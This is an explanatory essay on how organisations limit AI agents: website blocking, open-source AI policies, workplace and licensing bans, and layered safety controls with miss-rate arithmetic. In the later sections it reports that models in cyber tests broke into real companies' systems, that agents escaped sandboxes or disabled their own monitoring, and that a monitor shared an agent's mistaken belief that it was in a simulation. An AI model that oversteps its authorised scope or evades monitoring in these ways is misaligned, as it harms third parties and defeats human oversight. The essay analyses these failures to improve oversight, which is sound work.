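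Dvir Ginzburg, whose company Encore AI builds agents, argues that websites' defences against agents "filter for honesty rather than for risk". In *If you block an AI agent*, Ginzburg (2026) reports that about 26% of sites blocked Encore's agents when they visited more than 1,500 organisations' websites and identified themselves as agents. The test had no comparison group of agents that hid their identity, so it can't show how many more would have got in by hiding it. But the argument about incentives is sound, because honest agents are at a disadvantage if sites block them and miss many that don't identify themselves.

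### Signed identities

A bot can give any name it likes, so a name is weak evidence of who sent a request. Web Bot Auth, a system from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, uses digital signatures instead. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with a matching public key. Another company can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, which prevents the impersonation that Kim and colleagues found.

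Signatures help a site admit agents it has chosen to trust, but they don't help it detect agents that leave the signature out. The site can't block every unsigned request without also blocking people, because their browsers don't sign requests either. A signature also doesn't prove that the user approved a particular purchase or that the agent will carry out its instructions correctly.

Meta and Sierra, an AI company, lead a separate effort to create a protocol that would give personal agents identity credentials for sites to check. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined by 21 October, according to 智东西, and companies had not agreed on how to divide the financial benefits. If only some large agents carried the credentials, sites would still have to guess the identity of the rest.

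The case of Doubao suggests that identifying an agent isn't enough to get it access. ByteDance gave app makers a formal way to recognise its assistant and accept or refuse it, and the makers of 155 apps refused. An agent company therefore takes a risk when it signs its requests, because the signature makes a ban easier to enforce. The company benefits only if sites let signed agents do things that unsigned ones can't.

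Sites could offer such a benefit by letting customers delegate narrow tasks. A bank might let an agent read a balance for a day but not move money, and the customer could withdraw that permission at any time. The bank's software would enforce the limit, so the agent would never need the password. Only 1% of the organisations in Encore's test offered anything like this, and 94% could not accept a direct connection from an agent. Encore stands to gain if more businesses open up to agents, but it publishes its scoring method so that others can check the results.

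*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that sites publish their rules for agents in a form that software can read. A cooperative agent would learn more from these rules than from robots.txt, but if nothing enforced them, other agents could ignore them, as they can ignore robots.txt.

### The costs of keeping agents out

Blocking agents also harms users. A personal agent is much less useful if it can't use the websites of the largest shops, airlines and banks, and some people report that eBay closed their accounts because they used one. Canal expects sites to add more identity checks, which would also inconvenience people who never use an agent. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, warn that blocking also makes reliable information harder to find, because AI tools can then use only the sources that remain open.

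Meta says that a business that refuses a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. Ginzburg adds that the business may never notice the loss, since an agent that fails on one site can finish its task on a competitor's. Both have products to sell, and neither gives figures for lost sales. A shopper whose agent can't use Amazon may buy from Walmart, but may also open Amazon's app instead, in which case Amazon loses nothing and can still show the shopper its advertisements.

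News publishers weigh blocking differently because many of them earn money when people visit their pages. In a Pew Research Center study that Chen and colleagues cite, Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, note that AI can reduce demand for news but can also send publishers readers, so a block may protect a publisher's audience or shrink it. Charging for access is also difficult because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others, so a publisher that charges per fetch may receive one payment for many answers.

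Site bans can also push users to other services. A bank that blocks a well-known service may send some customers to a smaller one that disguises its logins, and the bank would then know less about what is happening in their accounts. No bank or shop has published figures on how often this happens.

Sellers without Amazon's reach may decide that the customers agents bring are worth the risk. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has opened those shops to agents. Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have joined Walmart in letting Muse shop on their sites.

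## Rules that keep agents out of particular kinds of work

An organisation can allow AI agents in general but forbid them for a particular activity, in a particular place or above a certain level of independence. Such a ban usually depends on people obeying it, whereas a shop that blocks agents from its website can refuse their requests. The ban works best when the rule-maker can detect a breach, has someone to punish for it, and can tell an agent from an ordinary tool.

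### AI policies in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and traditionally let outsiders propose changes through pull requests. AI has made plausible changes easy to write, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to review them. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied how popular projects have responded.

The researchers searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found AI policies in 245. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281. The three researchers then classified the policies by hand. Two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the labels.

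Of the policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Many that permit it still require a person to understand, review and test the work. The policies also contain 188 countermeasures against "AI slop", poor-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI.

| Countermeasure | Number | Share of the 188 countermeasures | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
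| Closing pull requests with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% | 32% |
| Banning or blocking users | 39 | 20.8% | 14% |
| Disallowing autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | 9% |
| Seven others, such as limiting the number of pull requests | 32 | 17.0% | – |

The last column assumes that no policy is counted twice in the same row. On that assumption, about one policy in eleven disallows autonomous agents. The share among all 2,000 popular projects is much smaller, because the search found no AI policy in 88% of them.

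These figures show which rules projects have adopted, but they don't measure the rules' effects. For example, they don't show how many bad pull requests a project closes after threatening to do so, or whether the threat reduces the number submitted. Hora and colleagues leave compliance and the effect on legitimate contributors to future research.

Maintainers also have trouble telling whether an agent acted on its own or was used as a tool. A programmer who has an agent write a change, then checks and submits it, complies with most of these policies. If the agent submits the same change on its own, it breaks the rule against autonomous agents, but the reviewer receives identical code. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) points out that contributors may also hide their use of AI or be vague about it.

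Some projects therefore judge visible behaviour. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, threaten to ban any account that acts like a bot, for example by sending pull requests in bulk, even if it belongs to a person. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label suspect submissions "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds, though an agent could write that response too.

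Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts pull requests only from its maintainers. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that AI may not be the only reason for this rule, and reports that two other projects, tldraw and Flue, automatically close outsiders' pull requests. Projects can enforce such rules without detecting AI, but the rules also keep out every human newcomer.

### Whether contributors' agents follow the rules

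A project's ban might still work if agents read it and refused to contribute. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested this in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, using four combinations of coding agent and model. They asked each agent to fix real faults in copies of 49 projects that had AI rules and to produce a finished pull request. When the software did not load the rule for them, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5% of runs.

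In projects that ban AI contributions, none of the four agents refused the work in any of its 29 or 30 valid runs. When the researchers quoted the ban in a file that each agent loads automatically, there were three refusals, all from GPT-5.5. In another version, the agent finished its work and then received a message that named the broken rule and asked it to correct the submission. The agents then withdrew their work in 0% to 23% of runs, depending on the agent.

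Agents complied much more often with rules that required an extra step. After a similar message about a missing disclosure, they correctly disclosed the use of AI in 55% to 97% of cases. A disclosure rule may therefore be more useful to a project than a ban, at least with the agents tested. Newer models may behave differently, and 30 runs without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 12%. Arguably, the person who starts the agent is responsible for obeying a project's ban, since an agent that refuses has to disobey its user.

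Agents also break ordinary project rules. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) checked agents' work on 500 coding tasks against project rules, such as those on documentation and testing. The agents usually fixed the fault but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Collecting the rules in one file for the agent to read raised compliance by only about nine percentage points.

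### Whether unwanted contributions fell

Evidence that bans reduce unwanted contributions is scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study linking explicit AI policies to more disclosure and fuller discussion during review, but neither outcome shows how many unwanted contributions arrive.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared activity in 294 popular projects in 2025 with a forecast based on the previous two years. Pull requests were 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week across all the projects. The share that maintainers accepted was about 1% below the forecast overall and 18% below it for people who contributed to a project only once.

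These figures can't show whether the bans worked. They end in December 2025, and of the 92 dedicated AI policy files whose history Hora and colleagues traced, 84 date from 2026. The forecast also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in 2025. A better test would compare similar projects with and without a ban, before and after the ban began.

A ban on newcomers would probably miss most of the extra pull requests. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and repeat contributors sent the rest. However, acceptance fell most for newcomers' pull requests, so they may take up a disproportionate share of reviewers' time.

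In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports had reduced the valid share from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. This removes a financial incentive to submit such reports without requiring the maintainers to detect AI, but honest researchers lose the reward too.

### OpenClaw on office computers

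OpenClaw is a free AI agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as a weekend project, under an earlier name, according to *ASTELD* (2026). Users give it instructions through messaging apps. It can read local files, run commands, send emails and install extensions written by strangers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that the agent needs the user's files and account credentials to do this, so an attacker who takes it over may get them too.

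In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the notices, reports that several organisations had to tell their superiors about existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that for some employees the ban also covered personal phones on the company's network.

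Other authorities gave advice instead of orders. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Kaohoon International's *China Restricts OpenClaw AI Use in Government and State Firms* reports that some Chinese local governments were meanwhile promoting OpenClaw.

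An employer can enforce a rule against agents on office computers better than an open-source project can enforce one among strangers. The employer owns the machines, can inspect them for the software and knows which employee uses each one. It would have much more trouble finding an agent that an employee runs at home to answer work emails.

The reports contain no count of installations before and after the notices. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) describes people selling uninstallation services on Chinese resale sites. This suggests that some users wanted to remove OpenClaw, but it doesn't show that they worked for the state or were obeying a notice.

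A ban on one named product is easy to apply, but employees can switch to a similar agent. Some open-source projects have worded their bans more broadly. The Requests project bans "unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw", which covers OpenClaw's rivals but leaves room for argument about what counts as unsupervised. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, instructs autonomous agents to remove the project from their list of targets. The refusal rates that Yang, He and Zhou measured give little reason to expect many agents to comply.

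### Waymo's cars on California freeways

California's restriction on Waymo's driverless cars is a clear example of a ban on one setting, although the cars aren't agents that work through written tool calls. Waymo began offering freeway rides to some passengers in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to end those rides in California, but still allowed the cars on other roads.

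Two incidents came before the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

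Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the DMV's order applied only in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had used freeways in five of the company's 13 operating areas.

The ban stops many safe freeway trips to prevent a few dangerous ones. A narrower rule against entering construction zones would disrupt fewer trips, but the cars would have to recognise each closure, which they had failed to do. The ban only requires software to identify a freeway, which it can do from a map. The ban's effect on overall safety is harder to judge, because some passengers will take the same trip on city streets and others will take the freeway with a human driver.

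California also has penalties short of a ban. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules under which police can cite the company that owns a driverless car for a traffic violation. Emergency officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. A company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

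### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

California removed one setting from the broad permission a system already had. Utah instead granted a narrow permission in October 2026, when it let an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

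These stages are more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. If the AI makes a certain mistake with one patient in 100, the mistake has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the first 100 patients. If it affects one patient in 1,000, it has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500. The physicians also have to notice the mistake, and their attention may fade if nearly every prescription is correct. Limiting the AI to a short list of skin treatments makes a missed error less likely to do serious harm.

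The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. The company must follow the proposal's safety procedures and can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Patients who are physically harmed keep any legal remedies that the agreement doesn't expressly waive. The pilot is too new to show how often the AI makes mistakes or whether the safeguards catch them.

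### Why a licence makes a limit easier to enforce

| Ban | Can the rule-maker see a breach? | Who is answerable? | Is the line clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents in open-source projects | Rarely | The holder of an online account | No, because a person and an agent can submit the same code |
| OpenClaw on office computers | Yes, by inspecting the computer | A known employee | Yes, but only for one product |
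| Waymo's cars on California freeways | Yes, because the cars drive in public | The company that holds the permit | Yes |
| Nolla's AI prescribing outside its list | Yes, if someone checks the prescriptions | The company that signed the agreement | Yes, because the treatments are on a list |

Someone who weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule if

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from breaking the rule

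Suppose an open-source contributor who breaks the rule has a 5% chance of being caught and losing an account that takes an hour to replace. The expected loss is three minutes' work. Waymo, by contrast, could hardly run an unauthorized freeway service in secret, and doing so would risk its permission to carry passengers anywhere in California.

A regulator can also act on every copy of a system at once when a licensed operator controls them all. Waymo controls all its cars, so the DMV didn't have to find and stop them individually. The restriction took effect six days after the Route 101 incident. By contrast, a maintainer who blocks one account doesn't affect copies of the same agent that other people run.

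Open-source projects could verify contributors' identities or require an endorsement from a trusted member. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 39% of 229 practitioners said they were likely to adopt such a rule, while 71% said they were likely to close suspicious submissions without review. Identity checks take more work and discourage newcomers, whom projects need as future maintainers.

A licence doesn't prevent mistakes. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones even though the company had good reason to keep them out. A licence also doesn't bind people who never apply for one. A foreign website could use AI to recommend acne treatments without Utah's permission, although it would still need a pharmacy to accept its prescriptions. Licensing therefore suits work that has to pass through something the state can watch, such as a public road or a pharmacy.

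### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers want to ban the highest level of autonomy in every setting. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model decides and opposes building fully autonomous ones. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

| Level | What the model decides |
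|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of the programmed paths to follow |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step to take next, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

The argument starts from the claim that people give up more control at each level of autonomy. They do give up more control over decisions about the task, but harm also depends on what the agent can access. An agent that writes its own code in a sealed test environment is at the top of the scale, yet it may be less dangerous than a multi-step agent with a company's bank login.

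Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with autonomy. Language models make mistakes and give inconsistent answers, and an agent that takes many steps can build on its own errors. An attacker who hijacks a more independent agent can also do more with it. The evidence is a review of research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, so it identifies ways for harm to grow without measuring how much. Even if models become more accurate, total harm could still rise if people respond by giving agents more tasks and more valuable ones.

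Mitchell and colleagues also hold that the benefits of more independent agents don't justify the added risk. They accept that such agents can save time and help people do things they otherwise couldn't, but they give special weight to safety because failures can kill people and cause other harms, such as the loss of private data. They also doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosophical sense, so they see no value in the systems' independence for its own sake. A critic could answer that the balance varies by task, since an agent that makes some errors may be better than an exhausted person or no help at all. The paper doesn't compare agents with those alternatives.

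The most persuasive premise is that an agent at the top level, which is free to write and run any code, could override the controls people would use to stop it. One reply is that outside controls don't need the agent's cooperation, since an agent without a password can't write itself a valid one. This reply may not be enough, because Claude models have already escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

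The ban's scope depends on which of the paper's definitions applies. The text defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, the ban would allow an agent inside an effective sandbox, and many defenders of autonomous agents could accept it. The paper's scale mentions only creating and running new code, which coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already do, so under that definition the ban would cover products that many programmers use at work.

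Finally, Mitchell and colleagues hold that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Whether they do depends on how people use that control. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic checker did, so requiring a person's approval wouldn't necessarily make an agent safer than a good automatic check would. People can also keep control by deciding in advance which tools and data an agent gets, so they don't have to stay alert through hundreds of requests.

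Anyone who accepts the whole argument still needs a way to enforce the ban. A government could inspect large AI companies and fine those that sell forbidden agents, but it would have far more trouble finding a programmer who builds one privately, as Steinberger's weekend project suggests.

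## Several controls at once, and gaps in their coverage

Companies usually combine several controls. An agent that prepares a quarterly report might run in a sandbox, with a filter that screens its drafts, a checker that approves its tool calls and a monitor that reviews the records afterwards. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it helps only if each control catches some of what the others miss.

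If two controls each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second control adds nothing and 10% still get through. For two controls with the same miss rate *m*,

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses: 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the controls always fail together. With a miss rate of 10%, a correlation of just 0.1 nearly doubles the share missed by both, to 1.9%. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

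The controls' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose one in ten harmful actions is hard to recognise, and every control misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Each control then misses 10% overall. Two together miss 6.8%, three miss 5.5% and even ten miss 1.4%, because most of what gets past the first control is also hard for the others to recognise. If all the errors were independent, three controls would miss only 0.1%.

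A second control that makes different mistakes from the first catches more harm, but it also blocks more harmless actions. If either of two controls can stop an action and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, together they block almost 2% when their mistakes are independent, but only 1% when their mistakes coincide.

### Why controls fail on the same cases

Two controls may lack the same information, such as who owns the job that an agent proposes to cancel. Similar models may also miss the same things. Claude learned to assess its own conversations from examples that Claude Mythos Preview wrote, so using both models to look for misuse may add less than using two unrelated ones. If one setting controls several safeguards, a single mistake can switch them all off.

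Even a person and a model can miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, the testers stopped six of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both. Controls that use different evidence, such as Anthropic's probe and the text classifier behind it, can do better.

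### Eleven months without filters

A control can also fail because nobody applied it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

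The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no later review could catch what the filter would have stopped. Adding more reviewers would not have helped, because none of them would have received the conversations.

The remaining safeguard was the vetting of contractors by outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. The company acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

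Anthropic had no log of the flagged traffic, so it had to go back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Claude marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. The remaining 62 are reassuringly few for 133 million exchanges, although that depends on how much Claude Sonnet 5 missed. The review also came too late to block any of the answers.

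*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes how Anthropic then retroactively changed the rating it had published in February for known chemical and biological weapons. The company now considers the risk higher than it had thought, but still no more than "low". It made the change because it had overestimated how much of its traffic the filters covered, not because the filters had become easier to break.

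### Closed tests with a live internet connection

In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of text from another machine. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

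Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that accompany its released models, because such tests measure what a model can do without them. The main safeguard was therefore supposed to be a closed network, but the network was connected to the outside. Nobody had checked every connection beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were off limits, so only the models' own training could keep them from accessing other people's computers.

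The models responded differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but continued, and eventually gained access to several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it.

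The repository's own security software removed the package after about an hour. This control belonged to another organisation, so Anthropic's mistake could not disable it.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It found the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

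The search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records that included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for an outside investigation. The company then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as serious.

A closed network would have prevented these break-ins, but some tests give a model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one that the UK's AI Security Institute ran, again with the cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

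### Whether the network was the only thing that failed

In July Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. By September it had concluded that the models had also pursued their task recklessly and dismissed evidence that the systems were real. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that it had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration and later retracted the claim. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

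Which explanation is right matters for defence in depth, because if only the network failed, Anthropic could fix it and still rely on the models' judgement as a backup. In a simulated test with no solution inside the permitted scope, however, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real network, but a 30% failure rate there would still make their judgement a weak backup.

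Instructions can make a model less likely to take unauthorised actions. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

Anthropic also tested whether its other controls would have caught the three main incidents.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
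| Claude Fable 5's filters against hacking | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

These results suggest that the break-ins happened mainly because controls were missing, not because they were inaccurate. But three incidents are a small test, and Anthropic may have designed the new monitors with such cases in mind.

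The last control, a monitor, made the same mistake as the agent. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The monitor read that reasoning, also classified the environment as simulated and therefore found no real harm. Yet when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool-call results without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to treat the results as signs of a real system. Two controls built on the same model may therefore make different mistakes if one of them never reads the agent's explanations. Auto mode's checker already doesn't read them, although it would have missed one incident too.

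Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's changes up to the end of August, including more thorough monitoring, more secure test environments, and requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### The safeguards in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that disclosed the contractor gap, also assesses the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. It describes four groups of blocking measures for Anthropic's own use of its models:

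- security for the model's weights, the numbers that a model consists of and that a thief would need to copy it
- sandboxes during training and testing
- reviews of proposed code changes
- sandboxes and blocking classifiers for models that staff use internally

Automated monitors also read records of the models' work after the event. These monitors can limit damage that builds up slowly or that staff can reverse, but they can't prevent irreversible actions, so protection against those depends on the blocking measures.

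Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by harmful tendencies that it knows about or that appear only in particular situations, as long as the model is working inside the company. For unknown tendencies that affect a model's behaviour generally, it considers prevention only "somewhat likely".

The overall verdict of "low" risk (up from "very low" in February) also depends on claims about the models themselves. Anthropic argues that they probably lack strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to have severe, general harmful tendencies. Even if one claim is wrong, the risk may still be low if the others hold.

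Errors in these claims can also be correlated. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test could hide both an ability and a harmful tendency, which would undermine two of the claims at once. Anthropic also warns that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

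Anthropic disclosed another failure of coverage besides the contractor gap. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among its contents a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### METR's second opinion

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the *Risk Report* on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the *Risk Report* "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

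Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the *Risk Report*, so it was not an independent test of the safeguards. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions. To review the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic has given METR much wider access, including to transcripts and staff, under an initial eight-week agreement.

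METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If a model can't yet carry out a catastrophic plan, the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that the controls would stop a model that could. Each more capable model then needs a new assessment, even if Anthropic keeps the same safeguards.

### Measuring the whole system

A whole system's miss rate also has to count the harmful actions that never reach a control:

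overall miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)*j*

where *u* is the share of harmful actions that no control examines, and *j* is the share of the rest that gets past every control. The table compares one control that misses 10% with two such controls whose errors are independent.

| Harmful actions that no control examines | Overall miss rate, one control | Overall miss rate, two controls |
|---:|---:|---:|
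| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 15.4% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 25.8% |

If a quarter of harmful actions go unexamined, even a perfect second control cannot bring the overall miss rate below 25%. Gaps of this size are realistic. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. The overall miss rate would be higher if harmful activity were concentrated in the unmonitored traffic.

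Coverage can also shrink while a system is running. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents weakening their own monitoring.

A company can look for gaps by counting how often each control acts on each route into the model. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 filter, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 blocks, but the contractor platforms produced none. A daily count that included every platform, even those that sent no logs, could have exposed the missing filters within days. The company could test each platform more directly by sending a harmless message that should always trigger the filter.

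To measure shared failures, a company has to record every control's decision on the same test cases, including cases that another control has already blocked. If testing stops at the first block, the company won't learn whether the second control would have caught the action on its own. It also needs to repeat the test with realistic faults, such as a missing log or an open network connection, because a test with everything switched on can't show what one wrong setting would disable.

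Time to detection can matter more than the miss rate. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. The runs that led to the break-ins each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a live monitor to interrupt them.

Suppose a harmful run lasts 30 hours and does damage at a steady rate. A monitor that misses 20% of such runs but stops the others after one hour allows an average of 6.8 hours of damage per run. One that misses only 5% but takes 24 hours to stop the others allows 24.3 hours.
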